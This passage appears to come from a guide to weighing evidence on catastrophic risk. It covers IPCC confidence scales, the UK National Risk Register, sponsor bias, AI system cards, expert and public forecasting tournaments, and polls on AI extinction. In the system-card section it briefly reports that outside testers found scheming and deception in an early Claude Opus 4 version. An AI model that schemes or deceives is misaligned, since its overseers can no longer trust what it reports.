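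| RAND (Willis and colleagues) | RAND researchers | Unclassified studies, preprints and government papers | Mostly words, with figures where the evidence allows | Two named reviewers |
| *Global Risks Report 2026* | Forum staff, with an insurer and an insurance broker as partners | Mainly a survey of opinion | Rankings and percentages of respondents | An advisory board |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | More than 100 independent experts | Published studies, preprints and company documents | Ordinary words and lists of gaps in the evidence | A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, plus outside experts |

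The Forum's report is the easiest to misread, because its rankings come from several questions. *What could go wrong*, Existential Crunch's review of such lists, reports that respondents to the 2025 survey ranked armed conflict between states as the top risk for that year, but misinformation as the most severe risk over two years. The World Academy's chart uses the one-year ranking for 2025 and the two-year ranking for 2026, so armed conflict appears to have fallen from first place to fifth. In the one-year ranking, it fell only from first to second.

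Neither ranking gives a probability. The Forum counts something as a global risk if it would harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources, so a trade war can rank above a pandemic even if no one expects it to kill a million people. An assessor should grade this report as an expert survey. It is a weak one for any single hazard, because respondents rate more than 30 risks and few can be specialists in more than one or two.

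### The IPCC's two scales

IPCC authors rate their confidence in most findings and also give a likelihood for some. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the rules in a 2010 guidance note for authors. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on evidence and agreement. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the highest confidence, but there is no formula for the combinations in between.

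Likelihood is a probability expressed in words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

The bands overlap on purpose, so an outcome that is "likely" could also be almost certain.

People often confuse the confidence and probability scales. Willis and colleagues, who use a similar confidence scale, warn that low confidence means the current understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low. A good new study should therefore move a low-confidence estimate of 30% much further than a high-confidence one.

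### How a severe outcome drops out of a summary

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and to explain why they are reporting them. Authors seldom attach a likelihood to such findings. Limiting which findings are reported and leaving out likelihoods are both sensible, but together they can hide the outcomes that someone assessing catastrophic risk most needs to see.

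In 2021 the IPCC projected that, with very high emissions, the sea would probably rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. The IPCC called this range "likely", which leaves up to a third of the probability outside it. If half of that is above the range, the chance of a rise of more than 1.01 metres is up to about one in six. The summary for policymakers added, with low confidence, that the IPCC couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because nobody understands well enough how ice sheets break up. It gave no probability for this. A planning document that includes only the likely ranges will therefore have 1.01 metres as its highest figure. It will leave out the 2-metre rise because experts know too little about it, which isn't evidence that it won't happen.

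Willis and colleagues avoid this problem by making probabilities secondary to describing how each catastrophe could unfold and how good the evidence is. They argue that a table of probabilities would not be a useful comparison, because the evidence for many of their six hazards is too sparse and the hazards differ too much. They also doubt that structured elicitation would help with very new or poorly understood risks. However, someone dividing a budget between hazards still needs some idea of how likely each one is, and the published estimates that Willis and colleagues report for nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

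The UK's National Risk Register deliberately excludes some severe outcomes. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) explains that each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) told departments to base these scenarios on background information such as intelligence, accurate data or historical precedent. This keeps planning realistic and stops one department from comparing its most extreme scenario with another's mild one, but it also makes a scenario about an unprecedented event hard to justify.

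The pandemic entry in the UK government's *National Risk Register* shows the danger of planning around a single scenario. Until 2023 that scenario was a disease like influenza, and the government expected a plan for it to work for other respiratory diseases too. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. In the 2025 edition, officials described using several varied scenarios in response.

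The register's scoring also hides differences:

- The top score for deaths starts at just over 1,000. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, and a disaster with 1,100 deaths would get the same score for deaths.
- The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2% in five years. Willis and colleagues put the chance of a volcanic supereruption at 0.0067% a year, or about 0.03% in five years, which would share a band with events a thousand times rarer.
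- Likelihood covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks. A 5% to 25% chance is about 1% to 6% a year over five years, and about 2.5% to 13% a year over two. A pandemic and a cyberattack in the same column may therefore have quite different yearly chances.

The main matrix in the UK's National Risk Register shows each risk as a number in one box, without its uncertainty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government put the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1% to over 25% and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. Long-term risks from AI and climate change aren't on the matrix because the UK government assesses "chronic" risks separately, so their absence doesn't indicate how officials rate them.

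### The glacier date

In 2007 the IPCC's volume on the effects of climate change described the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. The date came from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on an interview with one glaciologist. No published study supported the date.

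Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick that lose about a metre a year can't disappear in three decades. The same passage predicted that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, but the Himalayas have only about 33,000 square kilometres of glaciers. Those figures match a 1996 estimate by the glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov for all glaciers outside the polar regions, but his date was 2350, which someone may have miscopied as 2035.

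The IPCC withdrew the glacier claim in January 2010. The IPCC and the United Nations then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The Council judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that authors hadn't properly dealt with reviewers' comments questioning the glacier passage. It also criticised authors for giving high confidence to statements too vague to be proved wrong, and recommended a conflict-of-interest policy and clearer rules on sources that hadn't been peer reviewed.

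One wrong date in a volume of nearly 1,000 pages is weak evidence against the rest. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency checked the regional findings in the same assessment and found no errors that undermined the main conclusions. The glacier claim also did not appear in the summary for policymakers. Summaries get far more scrutiny than the full chapters, but the chapters contain more of the severe and uncertain outcomes. A reader interested in catastrophes therefore needs to read the chapters and check their sources more carefully.

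### Do scientists play down the danger?

The glacier error was alarmist, but Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists more often err "on the side of least drama". One of their main examples is sea level, which rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's central projection was below 2 millimetres. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range excluded any future acceleration in ice flow because scientists had no agreed way to estimate it. Brysse and colleagues attribute this caution to professional norms. Scientists value restraint, and raising a false alarm may damage a scientist's career more than missing a danger that everyone else also missed.

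The evidence for a general bias toward caution is mixed. If caution lowered every projection, temperature forecasts should have been too low as well. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) found that 14 of 17 past projections of global temperature were consistent with observed temperatures after accounting for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The Dutch agency found that the IPCC's 2007 summaries concentrated on harmful effects, which gives little sign of a reluctance to report dramatic findings.

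An institutional report may leave out a process that its authors can't model. If that process can only make the outcome worse, as faster ice flow does by raising sea level, the report's estimate will be too low. An assessor should look for omissions of this kind instead of raising every institutional estimate by a fixed amount. The ice-sheet example doesn't show whether specialists in pandemics or AI make similar omissions.

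### Sponsors and governments

Institutions tend to see the risks that concern them. In the reports it charts, the World Academy of Art and Science finds that insurers emphasise new liabilities, intelligence agencies security, and development organisations human welfare. This needn't be dishonest. For example, Congress specified the six hazards that Willis and colleagues covered, so their report can't be evidence that those are the six largest.

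The Department of Homeland Security paid for that work, and some of its officials advised on it. One of the two reviewers, Debra Knopman, worked at RAND, while the other, the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff, came from outside. In the UK, the departments that manage the risks also score them. A high score may help a department get money, but it also raises questions about why the country isn't prepared, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious. Expert panels challenge the scores, and in January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned an outside review of the whole method, which the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* describes. Most of the evidence is classified, so outsiders still can't check it.

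Governments influence the IPCC more directly, since they approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but they can't keep a passage that governments won't accept. In 2014 governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the underlying report. By contrast, the writers of the AI safety report have the final say, although governments nominate advisers. This protects the text but leaves governments freer to ignore it.

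The best measurements of sponsors' influence come from medicine. Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that drug and medical device studies funded by the manufacturer were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks on study quality didn't explain the difference, so an assessor can't assume that a well-conducted study is free of its sponsor's influence. Nobody has made a similar comparison for reports on catastrophic risk.

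### When developers assess their own systems

AI companies publish "system cards", which report on a new model's abilities and dangers. The same company builds the model, usually chooses the tests, and earns money if the model is released. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 shows why an assessor has to judge such a report one finding at a time.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found so much scheming and deception in an early version of the model that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice and reported that later training had largely fixed the problem. Outside testing therefore supported the finding of a problem, but the evidence that it was fixed came mainly from Anthropic.

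Anthropic also reported a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The company said it couldn't rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, and applied them as a precaution. Written plans are a poor substitute for laboratory work, where the later trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from using language models. But Anthropic's result was inconvenient for the company, which makes it more believable than a reassuring one would have been.

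A company's alarming result about its own model can be stronger evidence than a reassuring one. In an invented example, a company publishes a reassuring result for 95% of its safe models and 70% of its dangerous ones, and an alarming result for the rest. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.4 in favour of safety for a reassuring result, but 6 in favour of danger for an alarming one. This difference shrinks if companies gain from making their products sound powerful. If the company published alarming results for 20% of its safe models instead of 5%, the ratio for an alarming result would be only 1.5.

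Outside testing varies in independence, because the company may decide which version the testers see, how long they have and what they can publish. A finding deserves more weight if the testers had the final version and could have published a bad result without the company's permission.

### Checks for a reader

Most of these checks take minutes, and the last can take an afternoon:

- Find the method and the definitions. Willis and colleagues use "aleatory" for uncertainty that research can reduce and "epistemic" for what can't be known, which is nearly the reverse of what most risk analysts mean.
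- Compare the summary with the chapter, looking for outcomes that lost their probability or disappeared.
- Test one striking number against simple arithmetic, such as the thickness of a glacier divided by how fast it melts.
- Check who reviewed the report, whether they could see the underlying evidence, and whether the authors had to answer them.
- Compare the date of the newest evidence with the date on the cover.
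- Follow the important citations back until you reach someone who measured, modelled or estimated something.

The last check is whether a report adds new evidence or repeats evidence already counted. The IPCC's figure of nearly 2 metres rests partly on the 2018 ice sheet elicitation led by Jonathan Bamber, so an assessor who counts both counts the same experts twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their own tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 was one of those models. An assessor who has already counted its system card should give the report's statement no further weight for that model, though the other companies' tests may be new evidence.

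A report that only repeats existing studies can still be useful, because it may include some that the assessor missed or show that two of them conflict. If it explains how the studies were weighed, that judgement counts as expert opinion, with a small weight of its own. If the underlying evidence is classified, as it is for much of the UK register, the assessor can't tell how much of it is new and should assume that some of it has already been counted.

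## Comparing expert and public judgements of how likely a hazard is

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people about ten events with known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance" of extinction. The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

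The follow-up gave people no new information about extinction, so at least one of the two medians is a poor measure of what they believed, and both may be. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said on a podcast by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a similar pattern, in which people tend to overestimate how likely rare events are and to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

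The "1 in X" format has its own problems. When the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that was left, perhaps meaning only that extinction was very unlikely. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) cites an experiment in which 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. But the students were judging things like exchange rates over the next two months, where the right answer is seldom as low as one in a million.

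Examples can also raise people's estimates. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then raised this to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. He put the true figure at about one in 50,000. One person's answer to one question is very weak evidence, but researchers can use rare events with known rates to test which question format produces more accurate answers.

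When Karger spoke in 2024, the institute hadn't tried the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be very large. For example, a 1,000-fold reduction would lower the experts' median estimate for extinction from 6% to about 1 in 17,000.

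The public's estimate of 5% deserves almost no weight as independent support for the superforecasters' 1% or the experts' 6%, even though it lies between them. The same members of the public gave a very different answer when the institute changed the question.

None of this shows that experts do any better. The usual argument for giving more weight to formally elicited expert judgement is that the experts know the subject, have had feedback on their earlier judgements, record their reasons, give answers that can be scored, and answer carefully designed questions. The last three are features of the procedure rather than of the experts, and a well-funded poll of the public could include them too.

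### What people count as risk

Experts and the public may also disagree because they are answering different questions. From the 1970s onwards, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many scales, such as how voluntary, controllable and well understood each one was. This is the psychometric approach to studying public risk perception, meaning people's judgements of how likely, bad and acceptable a hazard is.

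People's ratings of hazards repeatedly clustered into two groups. *Dread* covers hazards that people find frightening, uncontrollable and able to kill many people at once. *Unfamiliarity* covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to take effect. Nuclear power scored high on both and bicycles low on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they said it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

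Wright and colleagues describe a 1985 study in which Slovic and others asked four groups to rate 30 activities and technologies by the risk of dying across American society. The groups were members of the League of Women Voters, university students, members of a business and community club, and 15 professional risk experts. The correlation between ratings and annual deaths from each hazard was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the other groups, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring these figures shows that annual deaths accounted for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only 25% to 38% in the other groups' ratings.

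Slovic's team thought that most of the experts had taken "risk" to mean something like deaths per year, while lay people had not, so a person who rates nuclear power as riskier than driving may still know that cars kill more people. When the team asked directly about qualities such as control and voluntariness, experts and lay people rated the hazards similarly. Wright and colleagues suggest that the lay groups might have matched the death rates better if they had understood that death rates were the standard.

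An assessor can't treat answers to a poll about "risk" as probability estimates. Engineered viruses and advanced AI seem likely to score high on dread and unfamiliarity, so people might rate them as very risky whether the chance of catastrophe was one in ten or one in ten million. If so, the rating is almost no evidence of which chance is correct, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The rating may still matter for deciding what to do, because a society can reasonably spend more to prevent deaths that people cannot control.

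### Nine comparisons of experts and the public

In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts' and lay people's judgements of risk. They found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately.

Most of the nine studies found that experts saw less danger than the public did. This is weak evidence about which group was right, because eight of the studies never checked the answers against what happened. Either group may have been right, or they may have meant different things by "risk". Only Slovic's 1985 study compared the answers with actual death rates, and its 15 experts can't all have specialised in every hazard they judged, which included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. Those experts saw more danger than the lay groups did in 26 of the 30 hazards.

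The review removes most of the support for the claim that experts judge risks better than the public, but it doesn't support the claim that the two groups judge risks equally well. Studies that never measured accuracy would have produced the same results whether or not experts were more accurate.

Wright and others later ran a fairer test, comparing students with life insurance underwriters, whose work involves assessing the risk of death. Both groups estimated how common various dangerous events were and how often each one was fatal. They ranked the events roughly correctly but overestimated nearly all of the frequencies, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters were better at judging how many times more deaths one event caused than another, although both groups underestimated these ratios.

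### When knowledge and feedback help

How the underwriters learn helps explain their poor results. Their employers assess trainees by how closely they agree with senior underwriters, and an underwriter who accepts a bad risk may not find out for 20 years. This kind of training can therefore pass on senior underwriters' mistakes as easily as their skills.

Weather forecasters work in much better conditions, because they have plenty of data, practise putting numbers on their uncertainty and soon find out whether it rained. In the United States, their judgements about some kinds of weather have been more accurate than purely statistical forecasts. Feedback isn't always enough, though. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet in one study they were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up. A likely reason, mentioned by Wright and colleagues, is that dealers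 have no motive to pay attention.

In an earlier review of expert performance, Bolger and Wright found six studies in which experts did well and nine in which they did badly. They concluded that experts judge well when the question falls within their daily work and that work gives them usable feedback. If either condition is missing, experts may do no better than novices.

Questions about catastrophes rarely meet both conditions, partly because people act on the forecasts. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn gave the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, gives it poor service, gets a bad tip and concludes that he was right.

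Experts' knowledge is useful even when they get no feedback on their estimates. A virologist knows which changes would help a virus spread between people, while most members of the public couldn't name one. That knowledge should improve the virologist's estimate of each step towards a pandemic and help rule out scenarios that merely sound plausible. But the virologist can't tell from it whether the final probability should be 1% or 0.01%. An assessor should therefore give experts' accounts of mechanisms much more weight than the public's, but favour experts' final probabilities by a smaller margin.

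### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. Karger has said that the organisers spent about six months on definitions. Participants first made their forecasts privately, then argued in teams online. They could win money for explanations that their teammates found useful.

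The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, compared with 9% for the median superforecaster. A catastrophe here meant that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died within it. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI:

| Median chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
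| Before the discussion | 6% | 0.5% |
| At the end of the tournament | 3% | 0.38% |

The gap on AI fell by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this narrowing to persuasion, because the experts might have been reacting to news about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because their forecasts for 2100 could not be tested soon.

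The format may also have been to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting a week or more for replies and writing to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. In a later project, in 2023, the institute had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics work on the question for eight weeks, and looked for near-term questions whose answers would bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that such a question was expected to close about one percentage point of a 20-point gap between the groups. Much of their disagreement was about timing, and they agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%.

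Recording people's reasons was supposed to help them agree, and here it mostly didn't, but the reasons still help an assessor weigh the answers. Karger remembered an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion rather than evidence. An assessor who reads that exchange knows not to count the expert's forecast and Ord's as independent estimates. If a poll reports only a percentage, the assessor can't tell whether any answers were borrowed in this way.

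Who took part also matters. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another commenter quoted the finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in that movement, so part of the gap between the two groups may reflect their different involvement in it.

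The organisers also asked forecasters to predict each other's answers, as a stand-in for accuracy on questions that can't be scored for decades. Matt Clancy reports in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy suggests that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments gave lower estimates of the risk.

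Another explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. If most forecasters give low estimates, someone with a low estimate will predict the others well just by assuming they agree, while someone at 32% who assumes the same will predict them badly. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Skill at predicting other forecasters is therefore weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

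### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups' forecasts on these questions, which covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology.

In a forecasting tournament, experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters had nearly identical overall scores. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Neither experts nor superforecasters, taken individually, beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

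The overall tie conceals a large difference on AI, where both groups expected too little progress but superforecasters were further off:

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
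| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 for each of the four outcomes. The outcomes weren't independent, because all four resulted from rapid improvement in language models. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about three to one. If they had been independent, they would together have favoured it by about 65 to one.

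The experts' forecasts for climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' forecast of 0.32 million and an actual 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which was right for AI but wrong for climate technology. The AI results may therefore partly reflect a general habit of expecting fast change.

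Neither result shows who is right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. This may be because the questions couldn't distinguish between the two views. As Karger pointed out before the scoring, an exponential curve looks much like a flat line at the start, so people with very different views of 2100 may give similar forecasts for next year.

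The clearest difference was between the tournament's participants and the public. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would be about the 3rd percentile. This comparison is the best direct evidence for giving experts' probability estimates more weight than the public's, and unlike most of the nine earlier comparisons, it measured accuracy.

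Expertise may not explain the whole gap. The tournament's participants had months to think, with teammates and prizes, while the public only answered a survey. Many of the questions were also about unlikely events that didn't happen, so a person who answered 5% scored worse than one who answered 0.1%. The same habit of giving high numbers for unlikely events made the public's answers about extinction so unreliable, so the test measured a relevant skill. But it doesn't show how the public would score with a better answer format and four months of practice.

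Combining the participants' forecasts also helped, as the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Where possible, an assessor should use a group's median instead of a single eminent expert's forecast.

### The 2026 panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions about AI. The public panel has about 1,400 members, many of them keen participants in earlier research, and the institute reweights their answers to match the American population. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote a total of more than 460,000 words explaining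 their answers.

The table gives results from two spring 2026 surveys, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The entries on software tasks use measurements by METR, an organisation that tests the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person.

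| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year by which AI has an even chance of completing 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
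| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The public was the least worried about a major accident or attack and the least hopeful about AI overall, and it expected the slowest progress. The public can underestimate danger as well as exaggerate it. If the experts are right, an assessor who assumed that the public always exaggerates danger, and scaled its answers down, would have moved the 35% in the wrong direction.

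One question was partly answered before the survey closed. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest task was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and not far below the other two medians.

The superforecasters, who in 2022 had been the slowest to expect progress in AI, now expected it sooner than the experts did. Among people who answered both the first survey and the one in spring 2026, superforecasters also raised their forecasts of AI's importance the most. Their average forecast for 2040 rose by 0.39 points on a scale of up to 10, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. An assessor would hope to see this from people who pay attention to feedback, but forecasts that move in the direction of recent news aren't necessarily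 right.

The smallest event in the first row falls far short of a global catastrophe. The median expert put the chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Quoting either figure without its scenario would be misleading.

Even carefully designed survey questions can contain mistakes, but publishing the questions makes the mistakes easier to find. An early survey asked panelists what percentage of the panel would later pick each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. Critics objected that this percentage is different from the scenario's probability, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, according to the update to *Introducing LEAP*. The critics could identify the problem because the exact question was available to them.

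### When local people knew better

In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Officials restricted sheep sales and expected the problem to last about three weeks. Their scientists had relied on evidence from clay soils, which trap caesium, but the hill farms are on acid peat, where plants keep absorbing it. The last restrictions ended only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that the scientists had also ignored the farmers' knowledge of sheep. When researchers planned an experiment using fenced plots, farmers warned that hill sheep wouldn't thrive in them. The researchers later abandoned the experiment.

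Something similar happened in Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in 2014. Residents complained about brown, foul-smelling water while officials told them it was safe. Tests the following year found dangerous levels of lead in the water and elevated levels in children's blood.

The farmers and residents had evidence that officials lacked, because the hazard was on their land or in their tap water. They were judging something that was already happening, and on that question they were closer to being the experts. Nobody has that kind of local knowledge of human extinction, or of a virus that doesn't exist yet. These cases are a good reason to ask exposed people what they have seen, but not to use a national poll to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe.

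Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember when residents were right and officials were wrong, and mostly forget the local scares that came to nothing. These cases show that official judgement can fail badly, but they can't show how often the public does better.

Mad cow disease is a less clear-cut example. Wright and colleagues note that in the early 1990s British politicians selectively used expert predictions to reassure people who were afraid of catching the disease from beef. In 1996 the government acknowledged that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease this way. The public's fear had been justified and the official reassurance had been far too confident, but people who rightly distrusted it could still have no idea how many would die. Fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of the disease, while some scientists' upper estimates had run to many thousands.

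### Polls on whether AI will destroy humanity

In September 2026, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for *Politico* about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said this was "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% "moderate", so 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

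The 63% result can't be converted into a probability that AI will destroy humanity, because the answers are words that people use very differently. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%, which someone else might call terrifying. The result also doesn't mean that 63% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity.

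The answers also mix two scales. "Almost certain" describes how likely something is, but "significant" and "moderate" can describe how much it matters. Someone who believes there is a 1% chance of everyone dying could reasonably call that a significant risk, as could someone who believes the chance is 50%. The wording as reported has no time frame, so some people may have been thinking of the next decade and others of the next thousand years.

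The poll's timing makes it less independent of industry leaders' warnings. Public First interviewed people on September 13–15, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced AI and other industry leaders agreed. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings. Some respondents were probably repeating these warnings, which an assessor may already have counted. The margin of error of 2.2 percentage points doesn't account for any of these problems.

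Other polls ask slightly different questions and get different numbers. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and nearly all of those who thought extinction likely left it out. They may think extinction is far off or that voting can't prevent it, or they may have said "likely" only because a pollster mentioned something alarming. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Significant harm is much less severe than extinction, and the question assumed the absence of measures that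 might prevent it.

Sample selection can matter even more than question wording. The graduates gave a median of 2% for AI extinction, while the self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave roughly 50%, although the Harvard question also covered permanent disempowerment.

The *Politico* poll is good evidence that worry about AI is widespread and crosses party lines, since 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. If Public First repeats the question, the results can also show whether worry is growing. But the poll is very weak evidence of how likely AI is to be a serious threat to humanity. Suppose an assessor thinks that a result like this had an 80% chance of appearing if AI is such a threat and, given the news that week, a 70% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.14, which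 would raise a starting probability of 10% to about 11%.

A pollster could improve on existing polls about AI and extinction without recruiting experts. The questionnaire would ask how likely one specific event is by a given date, such as the death of a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Half the sample would answer in percentages and half in the "1 in X" format, and everyone would also answer a few questions about rare events with known rates. If the two halves still differed by a factor of thousands, the assessor should ignore the numbers. If they agreed, and the same people did well on the known rates, their answers would deserve more weight than those from any of the existing polls.

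## Combining the sources into one estimate

After grading the sources, an assessor still has to combine their estimates into one. Suppose the assessor wants the chance that a solar storm will disable a continent's power grid within ten years. The solar storm study's estimate was 2%, which the assessor raised to 2.8% to allow for a flawed argument. The other estimates are 6% from an expert panel, 5% from an institutional report and 30% from an opinion poll. All these figures are invented.

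For the town below a volcano, the assessor multiplied likelihood ratios. That doesn't work directly here because each source gives a finished probability, which already includes what people believed before they saw the evidence. The usual alternative is pooling, which combines several probabilities into one using a formula. Each source gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so raising one source's weight means lowering the weight of at least one other.

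### Two kinds of average

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

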